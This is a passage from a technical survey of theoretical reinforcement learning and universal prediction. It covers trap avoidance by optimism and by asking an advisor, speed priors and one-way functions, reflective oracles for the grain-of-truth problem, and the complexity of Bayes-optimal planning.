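A more concrete suggestion of hers involves analytic functions. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, and knowing such a function exactly on any interval determines it everywhere. Suppose an agent can safely test doses of a drug up to 1 milligram. If the effect is an arbitrary computable function of the dose, the program that computes it may contain a clause that makes every dose above 5 milligrams fatal, and no dose in the tested range will reveal it. If the effect is analytic, there can't be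 such a clause, but the tests have to be extremely precise. Adding (dose/10)^10 to the effect changes it by at most one ten-billionth within the tested range, and by 1 at a dose of 10 milligrams. Kosoy also noted that finding the optimal policy in continuous problems of this kind is infeasible in general.

### Optimism about rewards

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of optimism. Their agent keeps a finite set of candidate environments and acts on whichever promises the most:

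choose the policy π that maximises the highest value of V(π, ν | h) over all candidates ν

They justify this by relaxing the betting axioms from their earlier work. A Bayesian who is eager to take one side of a bet must refuse the other, whereas the optimist must accept at least one side and may accept both. They argue that this relaxation is reasonable when an agent sees the outcomes only of bets it accepts, because accepting is then the only way to learn.

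Optimism can make even a single-prior agent such as AIXI nearly optimal. Suppose the mixture ξ dominates the true environment μ and, from some time on, the optimal value in ξ is always at least the optimal value in μ, so that Vmax(ξ | h) ≥ Vmax(μ | h). By on-policy convergence, the value of AIXI's policy in μ approaches its value in ξ. Its value in ξ is Vmax(ξ | h), which is at least Vmax(μ | h), so the agent eventually becomes nearly optimal in μ given its current history h.

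Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a line of six positions. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0, and loses 1 per step at each of the four positions in between. At the right end the reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights on the two environments, walking to the right end has an expected total of about −1.5, so the agent stays put, even though the walk is worth about +3.1 in the good environment. Sunehag and Hutter improve the agent's behavior by adding a false hypothesis, a third environment with an enormous reward at the right end. A weight of 1% on a reward of 100 is enough to send the agent there, where it learns the actual reward.

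For a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one, they also bound the number of mistakes. With eleven environments and γ = 0.99, the agent's value falls short of the best attainable by more than 1% of the maximum on at most about 4,600 steps. The bound grows with the number of environments and would be too large to be useful for large classes, so they build environments out of separate "laws" that the agent can refute one at a time. Twenty fixed yes-or-no features make about a million environments but only 40 laws, which reduces the bound from 480 million steps to about 9,200.

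These bounds don't make traps less dangerous. In the G and H example, the optimist presses B because B yields 1 in G, even though the true environment may be H. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could meet their standard by destroying itself. They consider letting a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some candidate environment, with the optimist choosing among the rest. In G and H, that leaves only A. On the two-button panel, the pessimist rules out both buttons, and they concede that the agent would then have to consider both again. If the candidates were all computable environments, the pessimist would always rule out every action, since for each action there is an environment that punishes it forever.

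In 2018, Kosoy knew of Sunehag and Hutter's work on optimism but wasn't convinced by their formalism. Her optimistic prior lowers the weight of environments where the agent would incur regret, whereas their agent acts on the candidate environment with the highest expected reward. An environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does loses no weight under her formula, but their agent never acts on it.

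### Asking someone who knows

An agent that lacks the information to avoid a trap could also get that information from outside. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the two-button problem "Heaven or Hell" and describes three ways around it: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

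In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose any single action and observe the choice. The advisor must avoid traps and sometimes act optimally. Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling that permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold. Before taking an action, the agent checks it against the remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action, it might be a trap, so the agent delegates.

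On the panel, each hypothesis describes the advisor as well as the buttons. In X the advisor presses A, and in Y the advisor presses B. An agent that has drawn X wants to press A, but it delegates because the advisor would never press A under Y. The advisor then presses the right button, so the agent has no regret in either world, and the class becomes learnable even though no agent could learn it alone.

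The advisor serves the same purpose as the honest label. Adding a hypothesis in which the advisor presses A in Y would make the class unlearnable again. The assumption is still about the prior as a whole, since it concerns which pairings of world and advice get any weight, but it no longer restates learnability, because someone can investigate whether a particular advisor knows where the traps are.

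The agent doesn't need to delegate often. When its horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the number of delegations grows only by a factor of 10. The theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the algorithm needs the discount factor in advance.

A commenter on Kosoy's agenda asked why such an advisor should exist, since a human who takes over for one step while an AI system is partway through building a nuclear reactor might have no idea which actions are safe. Kosoy agreed this was a real problem. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning and that the AI learn to do the same, so that either could continue where the other stopped.

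Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, even an agent with a perfect mentor either keeps querying it at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their standard is strict because the total chance of catastrophe has to vanish. An average risk of 1% per step makes catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps.

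They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal, and that advice carries over between similar situations. Copying the mentor's action from one situation to another at distance δ is assumed to lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times δ. The agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is close enough. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking then both go to zero, without any prior over environments.

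The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. The guarantee compares the agent's performance with the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can outdo a mediocre advisor, but her bound requires a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues do without the list, but their agent may then need far more steps when situations differ in many respects. If n numbers describe a situation, average regret over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.01 takes a hundred million steps for n = 1 and 10^44 steps for n = 10.

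### Starting from a safe baseline

An agent may also begin with a policy that its designers know to be safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls one version of this "expanding safety envelope". In every state that the agent can reach by known safe actions, it knows at least one safe action. By exploring with these actions, it may learn that others are safe, and exploring with those may reveal still more. The agent's performance is then compared with that of the best policy that uses only actions it could have discovered to be safe in this way.

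This resembles the layered assumption, with the known policy in place of L₀. But here somebody has to name the baseline and vouch for it, so the learning algorithm can't be chosen as the baseline afterwards. Plaut and colleagues discuss some earlier work that also starts from a fully safe policy but periodically resets the agent to its starting point.

The new benchmark sets a lower target for the agent. If A is the known safe action in G and H, the best discoverable policy is to press A forever. An agent that does so has no regret under this benchmark, even in G.

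With a rich prior, the envelope may never expand exactly, because some hypothesis with positive weight will still treat the next action as fatal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects that any optimality guarantee for agents that sometimes take the risk would be intractable. It suggests the weaker goal that if the posterior ever comes close to a prior under which the agent can discover safe actions step by step, the agent should perform well from then on.

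Some problems have no safe baseline. In Kosoy's original version of the panel, an agent that presses neither button within a minute goes to Hell.

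## Which restricted classes contain their own universal mixture

Some of the assumptions in the previous section ruled out very little until Kosoy added a limit on computing power. Such limits also matter for the prior. No machine can compute the universal mixture exactly, so a designer might use a smaller class, such as the environments a computer can simulate quickly, and hope that a mixture over them is also quick to compute.

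This works only if the class contains its own universal mixture, meaning a member that dominates all the others. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains one, but the class of computable measures doesn't. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on universal Bayesian prediction, defines universal methods through the constraint of computability and presents Solomonoff and Levin's approach as an attempt to overcome the resulting conflict. The same conflict arises when the constraint is a limit on computation time.

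### The diagonal argument with a clock

Suppose a predictor ρ computes its forecast after n binary symbols in at most T(n) steps. As in the earlier diagonal argument, we build a sequence by always choosing the symbol ρ considers less likely, so ρ predicts every symbol badly.

Computing the next symbol from the first n takes one run of ρ and one comparison, which is T(n) steps plus a constant. Producing the sequence from scratch takes longer because each symbol needs its own run. If T(n) = n², the thousandth forecast takes about a million steps, and the first thousand symbols together take about 333 million. As before, ρ doesn't dominate the measure that gives this sequence probability one.

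Computing the new measure might take slightly more than T(n) steps, which would exclude it from a class with a limit of exactly T(n). But if a class allows those few extra steps, none of its members dominates all the others. This applies to linear, polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input length, and computer scientists usually treat this as the definition of "efficient". A mixture with positive weight on every polynomial-time measure dominates them all, so it cannot run in polynomial time.

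Fixing the polynomial in advance avoids this problem. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time measure can predict every source whose probabilities a machine can calculate within a given polynomial time, provided the machine reads only a logarithmic number of bits of its program. The second condition keeps the number of hypotheses small. With 2 log₂ n bits there are only n² programs, so if each runs for n² steps, running them all takes about n⁴ steps. The mixture is slower than its hypotheses but still runs in polynomial time. The choice of polynomial is arbitrary, though, and the method gives no guarantee for sources that need a larger one.

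### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, needs no such choice. It gives some weight to programs of every running time, and less to slow ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it together with a variant of their own. Writing |p| for the length of program p and t(p, x) for the number of steps it takes to print x, the three priors are as follows, with Schmidhuber's given up to a constant factor:

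- Solomonoff's prior: M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|
- Schmidhuber's speed prior: S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−2|p| / t(p, x)
- the variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x)

Each sum runs over the programs that print x. In the variant, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. In Schmidhuber's prior, adding one bit reduces the weight as much as doubling the running time twice. For example, if a 10-bit program prints x in 1,024 steps and a 12-bit program prints it in 64, the variant gives them weights of 2^−20 and 2^−18, so the faster program has four times the weight. Schmidhuber's prior gives both programs a weight of 2^−30.

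Under the variant, strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, so strings that need more than a million steps together have at most a millionth of the prior probability.

A program's contribution also shrinks as the data accumulate, because it needs more steps to print a longer string. This weakens dominance. Filan and colleagues consider measures whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate to within a constant factor. For every such measure μ there is a polynomial g such that

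S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x) / g(length of x)

Solomonoff's prior has a constant in place of g. With g, the proof of the loss bound still works, but total expected log loss can grow like the logarithm of n. If g(n) = n³, the bound is about 21 nats after a thousand symbols and 41 after a million. The loss per symbol still goes to zero.

On a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, a predictor based on the variant makes at most a logarithmic number of errors. On random sequences of n symbols, it makes at most order √(n log n) more errors in expectation than a predictor that uses μ itself. For a million symbols, that is about 3,700 if we ignore the constants, which depend on the environment and could be large.

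Schmidhuber's original speed prior has the same guarantee for deterministic sequences but no useful guarantee for random ones. A typical string of n coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits, so the factor 2^−2|p| gives it a contribution near 2^−2n, while its true probability is 2^−n. The resulting bound on loss grows in proportion to n, and any predictor could meet such a bound. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee does fail for random sequences, but they haven't proved it.

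Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, by the clocked diagonal argument. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the variant closely, the sequence constructed so that the approximation always predicts wrongly would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor could then make only logarithmically many errors on that sequence, but by construction it errs at every step.

The known algorithms take much longer than polynomial time. They work in phases, and phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The first 20 phases take about 40 million steps, and the first 40 take about 86 trillion. For Schmidhuber's prior, the programs that haven't finished after k phases contribute at most 2^−k, so a string of n bits needs roughly 2n phases and exponential time. For the variant, the proven bound on the remainder is only about 2/k. An approximation to within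 10% may then need about 20,000 phases for a ten-bit string, and the total time is doubly exponential in n. Filan and colleagues leave a wide gap between these running times and the lower bound, so faster algorithms may exist.

Both priors take less time to compute if the data come from a polynomial-time program. Schmidhuber's prior then takes only polynomial time along the sequence, while the variant takes exponential time. But unlike the variant, Schmidhuber's prior has no guarantee on random data. Its polynomial computation time also includes a constant of order 2^(2|p|), where p is the program behind the data, which is 2^2,000 for a 1,000-bit program.

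### Sequences that look random to every efficient predictor

One predictor fails on the diagonal sequence, but a slightly slower predictor can predict it. Cryptography suggests a stronger limit, a single source that no efficient predictor can predict.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes, as on the label in the previous section, is the usual candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most modern cryptography assumes they do. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses.

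*The program is still there* (2026) states that if one-way functions exist, one can efficiently sample strings of ℓ² bits that each have a fast program of little more than ℓ bits. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. With ℓ = 1,000, the string has a million bits and a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but an efficient search will almost certainly not find even one of 500,000 bits. If instead P = NP, meaning that every solution that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently, an algorithm can efficiently find the shortest fast program by determining its length and then its bits one at a time.

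The same problem arises in prediction. A mixture that gives weight 2^−1,000 to each seed loses at most about 693 nats over the million bits. An efficient predictor loses about 693,000, as much as one that always answers 1/2, because a noticeably better score would distinguish the string from coin tosses. The efficient predictor fails only because it lacks the time to find the seed, since the data are plentiful and the true source is in the class, with far from negligible weight for a string of that length.

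This is consistent with Vovk's result, because his machines read only a logarithmic number of program bits, few enough for an algorithm to try every combination. It is also consistent with the speed priors, whose computation times include a factor exponential in the seed's length.

### When time-bounded complexity is hard to compute

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. An algorithm can compute K^t by trying every program, but this takes exponential time. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. The theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

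"Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on a random n-bit string. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) adds that this must hold at all sufficiently large lengths. If p(n) = n, for example, the problem still counts as hard even if an algorithm succeeds on 99.9% of 1,000-bit strings. The requirement has to be this weak because most strings have almost no regularity, so an algorithm that always answers "about n" is nearly right on almost all of them. The difficulty is in computing the exact value.

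Later results brought the equivalence closer to prediction. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam showed that one-way functions exist if and only if ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is hard to approximate on average, for strings drawn from a distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample. Without time limits, describing two objects together takes about as many bits as describing the first and then the second given the first, in either order. The same paper cites an older result by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, two primes and their product determine each other, but only the multiplication is fast. Under a time limit, a short description of a whole sequence therefore doesn't guarantee an equally short description of its continuation given its beginning.

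Impagliazzo and Levin published the most direct theorem about forecasting in 1990. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) describes the task in terms of a program that turns random bits into an output. Given the output, an efficient machine must sample random bits that could have produced it, with almost the correct probabilities. If it can do this for the beginning of a sequence, it can run the program on those bits to get a plausible continuation. The theorem says that this "universal extrapolation" is possible, at infinitely many input lengths, if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

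*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes what efficient Solomonoff induction would look like in a world of that kind. It assumes that an efficient randomised algorithm can distinguish strings with a short, fast program from strings with no short program at all. Sequence prediction is then possible in polynomial time, and a sufficient number of data blocks is, up to logarithmic factors,

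n² · s · ε^−6 · δ^−5

Here n is the number of bits per block, s is the size of the program that generates them, and ε and δ are error tolerances. Halving both tolerances multiplies the requirement by 2,048. If one-way functions exist, the premise is false, because an algorithm that made this distinction would recognise pseudorandom strings.

A learner may be able to use a universal distribution without calculating its probabilities. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) points out that calculating the probabilities of a time-bounded universal distribution is, roughly, possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Its own method needs only approximate samples, which take little computation, since one can toss coins to write a program and run it until the time limit. Drawing a sample that agrees with a long history is harder, and Hirahara and Nanashima had to assume that one-way functions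 don't exist to do it efficiently. No method can predict a pseudorandom sequence as well as someone who knows the seed unless it breaks the generator. An efficient learner's guarantee must therefore restrict the sources or compare the learner with something weaker than the true source.

### Where Solomonoff's prior and AIXI belong

Even without time limits, the arithmetical hierarchy ranks functions by how hard they are to compute. Computable functions are at the bottom. Above them are the limit-computable functions, which a program can approach by successive guesses. A machine could compute these exactly if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The next level consists of functions that a machine with a halting oracle can compute only in the limit, and so on. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal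 agent should be at least limit-computable, because no ordinary program can approach anything higher.

Solomonoff's prior passes this test because its probabilities for strings are lower semicomputable. Its forecasts for the next symbol are ratios of these probabilities, and an estimate of a ratio can move down as well as up, so the forecasts are only limit-computable. If we remove the contributions of all programs that eventually stop printing, the prior itself is no longer even limit-computable, at least on some universal machines, because we can never confirm that a program will go on printing forever.

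AIXI has the same difficulty if its definition of value counts only the futures in which percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter prove that, on some universal machines, an infinite-horizon agent defined this way isn't limit-computable, even if it only has to come within ε of the optimum. If value instead counts each reward as it arrives, an ε-optimal agent is limit-computable.

Ties are a separate obstacle to exact optimality. If two actions have estimated values of 0.500 and 0.501, better estimates may reverse the order, and if the true values are equal, the order might keep reversing forever. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can stop comparing once the difference is small. The problem is milder for an agent that knows its environment, if that environment is a computable measure. Its exactly optimal policy is limit-computable, and an ε-optimal one is computable.

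The mixture ξ belongs to the class that AIXI mixes over, but AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than the environments in that class. This doesn't matter if the agent is alone. But if the world contains a second AIXI, the first agent's environment includes the second agent's decisions, and that environment is not guaranteed to be in the class.

### Agents that must predict each other

Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each acting optimally given their beliefs about the others. If every player's prior gives some weight, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. But the others choose their policies in the same way, so a suitable class of policies must contain the best responses to beliefs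 about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. For every t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that cooperates until the opponent defects, however long that takes, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over these policies is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good, which is also a policy in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

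Diagonalisation is again an obstacle for large classes. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player's program works out its move by simulating the other's, neither program ever finishes. If the second player can predict the first without being predicted itself, it wins every round, just as the diagonal sequence defeats ρ.

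### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way out in 2015, which Leike and colleagues then extended to agents that learn. All machines can toss coins and consult a common oracle. A query names a machine T, an input and a number p between 0 and 1, and the oracle's answer has to obey two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
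- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

In all other cases the oracle may answer at random. The rules also apply when T itself consults the oracle, which is why the oracle is called reflective.

A machine can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, which breaks the second rule. If it always answered 0, the machine would always output 1, which breaks the first. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither rule applies. This is the only consistent answer, and it makes 1/2 the correct forecast even though the machine is designed to contradict the oracle.

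A machine can vary p to search for the point where the oracle's answers change from 1 to 0, and so assign a probability to every machine's next output. If a machine sometimes runs forever without output, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible symbols. The resulting environments form a countable class that includes all the computable ones. Leike and colleagues prove that this class contains a mixture that dominates every environment in it. Unlike Solomonoff's, this mixture is a measure with no missing probability.

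The agent can also use the oracle to compute an optimal action. Suppose two actions α and β have values V(α) and V(β) in the mixture. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are optimal, so the ties that made AIXI hard to compute cause no trouble. Oracle machines can therefore compute Bayes-optimal policies, and the class of environments contains worlds inhabited by agents that follow them. As Leike notes, it also contains worlds inhabited by any modified version of these agents that an oracle machine can compute.

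A reflective oracle need not be as powerful as a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rounded answers to the first k queries, checks that these obey the rules when every machine runs for only k steps, then moves on to k + 1. If it gets stuck, it revises earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so every answer converges.

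### What the construction proves about learning

A Bayesian agent may still fail to explore when its class contains the true environment. Leike and colleagues show this with two dogmatic players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats the pattern α, α, β, and the other always plays α, because each expects hell if it departs from its routine. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The second never tries playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, which would win it every round.

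Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling described earlier, does explore. If all the agents use it over the reflective class and draw a new environment after each effective horizon, then for every ε > 0, the probability that any given agent's policy is within ε of a best response goes to one. This holds in every computable game with any number of players, even if the agents don't initially know that other players exist. With a suitable oracle, their policies are limit-computable.

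The theorem inherits the weakness of asymptotic optimality, since a trapped agent counts as playing a best response. The agents also learn nothing reliable about situations their play never reaches, so their policies may be poor there.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, revise and extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They say that the 2016 paper neither formulated nor proved a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for repeated games with known rules, where ordinary Bayesian players approach an equilibrium without added exploration. They also point out that the theorem for Thompson sampling needs weights that sum to exactly one. The usual weights 2^−K sum to less than one, so an agent that draws from them may fail to draw any environment.

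These results are consistent with John Nachbar's well-known impossibility theorems, which show that in many repeated games no class of policies can satisfy four natural conditions together. The reflective class violates one of these conditions, which is roughly that for every randomising policy the class contains a deterministic one that always picks actions the first could plausibly have taken. Some reflective policies consult the oracle about each deterministic machine in turn and avoid its action, so they randomise in a way that no deterministic member can imitate.

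Foster and Young found another obstacle. If a tiny random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then stop randomising, which makes them predictable and exploitable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the mixture enough to make two values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it means the equilibrium can depend on ties that the oracle creates.

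### Everyone needs the same oracle

There are many reflective oracles. When a machine runs forever without output, one oracle may treat it as a source of zeros and another as a source of ones. Two agents with different oracles therefore have different classes, and either class may lack the other agent's policy. The grain of truth is guaranteed only if all the agents share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to see what could justify this assumption.

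Choosing an oracle is like choosing a universal machine, except that no counterpart of the invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice. Wyeth and colleagues observe that every measure, however uncomputable, is computable with some reflective oracle. An agent with a limit-computable oracle can't reproduce all the forecasts of an agent whose oracle makes such a measure computable.

They suggest that a common oracle might be a reasonable model for the members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to defend when an agent is predicting itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own behavior instead of planning. It uses a model of its own policy to estimate how well each action would turn out if it later behaved as the model predicts, then takes the best one. Catt and colleagues assumed that the resulting policy lies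 in the class of policies the agent considers possible, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class for which this is true.

### Agents inside their own hypotheses

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, together with Hutter, take self-prediction further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their hypotheses are universes, which give the probabilities of actions and percepts together, whereas an environment gives only the probabilities of percepts given the actions. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself in the same way as it is about everything else.

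In the standard model, the probability of the agent's own action cancels out of Bayes' rule. Here, universes can assign different probabilities to that action, so taking it changes their weights. The proof that value is a fixed weighted average over hypotheses therefore no longer applies.

In one version of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. If the other player's move is independent of the agent's, defecting is always better. But an agent might give probability w to universes where the other player is an exact copy that makes the same choice, and otherwise expect the other player to cooperate or defect with equal probability. Cooperating is then worth 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w) and defecting is worth 0.2w + 0.6(1 − w), so the agent cooperates if w is greater than 3/7,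 or about 0.43.

An agent that reasons this way follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Causal decision theory ranks them only by their effects, and it recommends defecting even against a copy of oneself. Philosophers disagree about which is right, so the embedded theory depends on a contested view of rational choice as well as on a prior.

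A universal prior over universes gives more weight to universes with similar agents, without any special assumption. Two agents that run the same program need only one description of it, so a universe that contains both has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, but it may not be enough to justify cooperating in a particular game. In the example, it would have to raise w above 3/7.

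With reflective oracles, these agents also satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and their play approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the dogmatic agent's mistake remains possible. The table lists the main classes. "Inside" means that a class contains a mixture that dominates all its members.

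| Class | Location of a universal mixture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sources within a fixed polynomial time that use logarithmically many program bits | A predictor in a larger polynomial time | Vovk's predictor succeeds on every source in the class |
| All polynomial-time measures | Outside; the variant speed prior dominates up to a polynomial factor and takes at most doubly exponential time | Total log loss grows at most like log n |
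| All computable measures | Outside, among the lower semicomputable semimeasures | Total log loss stays below a constant |
| Lower semicomputable environments | Inside, but AIXI's policy is harder to compute than the class | Correct forecasts along the agent's own path; no guarantee of good action |
| Environments computable with one reflective oracle | Inside, and limit-computable for a suitable oracle | Thompson samplers that share the oracle approach best responses |
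| Universes computable with one reflective oracle | Inside | Embedded agents approach best responses to their own beliefs |

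## Priors a bounded agent could act on

A speed prior favours hypotheses whose predictions take little time to compute, but an environment that is quick to simulate can still be very hard to act well in. Suppose a lock displays a 2,048-bit number and gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent types in its two prime factors. Simulating the lock takes one multiplication, but opening it requires factoring the number, which no known method can do on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, even if the agent is certain that it faces this lock.

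That agent has only one hypothesis. Planning can also be intractable for an agent with several hypotheses, even if each one is easy to plan for on its own.

### A corridor that encodes a logic puzzle

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asserts that when there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A reduction from satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. Satisfiability takes a list of clauses such as "a or not b" and asks whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

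The agent is in a corridor with one room for each variable, and each room has a "true" door and a "false" door. The agent has one hypothesis for each clause, all equally likely. Under the hypothesis for "a or not b", the "true" door in room a and the "false" door in room b lead to Heaven, where the reward is 1 forever. Every other door leads to the next room or, from the last room, to Hell, where the reward is 0 forever. With n variables, each hypothesis is a deterministic Markov decision process (MDP) with n + 2 states. An agent that knew the right clause could reach Heaven by choosing one door correctly.

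Until it reaches Heaven, an agent that doesn't know the clause sees the same rooms in the same order under every hypothesis, so its choices amount to an assignment it could have chosen in advance. It reaches Heaven under exactly those hypotheses whose clauses the assignment makes true. If the agent is patient enough for the walk not to matter, its value is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. With the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", every assignment satisfies three, so the best value is 3/4, although the best value under each hypothesis alone is 1.

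If all m clauses can be true together, the best value is 1. Otherwise it is at most 1 − 1/m. A planner that always came closer than 1/m to the best value would therefore solve the puzzle. Coarser approximation is also hard. When every clause has three different variables, tossing a coin at each door satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be true together.

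The argument depends on Hell being a trap. If the doors to Hell led back to the first room instead, the agent could choose "true" everywhere on its first pass and "false" everywhere on its second. At least one of the two passes satisfies any given clause, so the agent would reach Heaven by the end of the second pass under every hypothesis.

The number of hypotheses also has to grow with the puzzle. When hypotheses are deterministic, evidence can only eliminate some of them, so an agent with ten hypotheses has at most 1,024 possible states of belief, which a planner can work through. "Small" in Kosoy's claim means that the numbers of hypotheses and states grow only polynomially. With k hypotheses, a planner can always get at least 1/k of the best value by following the optimal policy for the hypothesis whose weight times optimal value is largest.

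### Harder and easier cases

Kosoy left open whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than the NP-complete problems. It isn't for deterministic hypotheses and a limited number of steps, because a deterministic policy can produce at most one history per hypothesis, so a complete plan fits in a short list that a computer can check quickly. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) use the related fact that when a random draw selects one of several deterministic environments, the agent in effect faces a single deterministic environment whose starting state it can't see. They prove that planning stays NP-complete when an adversary selects the environment instead.

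Planning is harder when the hypotheses are stochastic. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a proof by Steimle and colleagues that finding the best policy for an unknown MDP drawn at random from a finite set is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and it is probably much larger than NP. The optimal policy may depend on the whole history, so even storing the policy can take exponential space.

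It is sometimes easier to determine whether an agent can succeed almost perfectly. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, describe a game with a deck of three cards, two of one type and one of the other. The player may draw and replace cards as often as they like before making a single, irreversible guess about which type is duplicated. After 100 draws, the chance of a misleading majority is well below 1%. For a broad family of goals, including reaching a chosen state, Bordais and Raskin show that a success rate arbitrarily close to 1 is possible under a prior with full support exactly when one policy can achieve it in every environment. If the chosen state gives a reward of 1 forever and an informed agent can always reach it, deciding whether such a success rate is possible is the same as deciding whether the class is learnable. This problem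 is PSPACE-complete in general but takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. More modest guarantees can be harder to settle. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, found an NP-hard planning problem with only two environments and no loops, where one policy has to meet a target in both.

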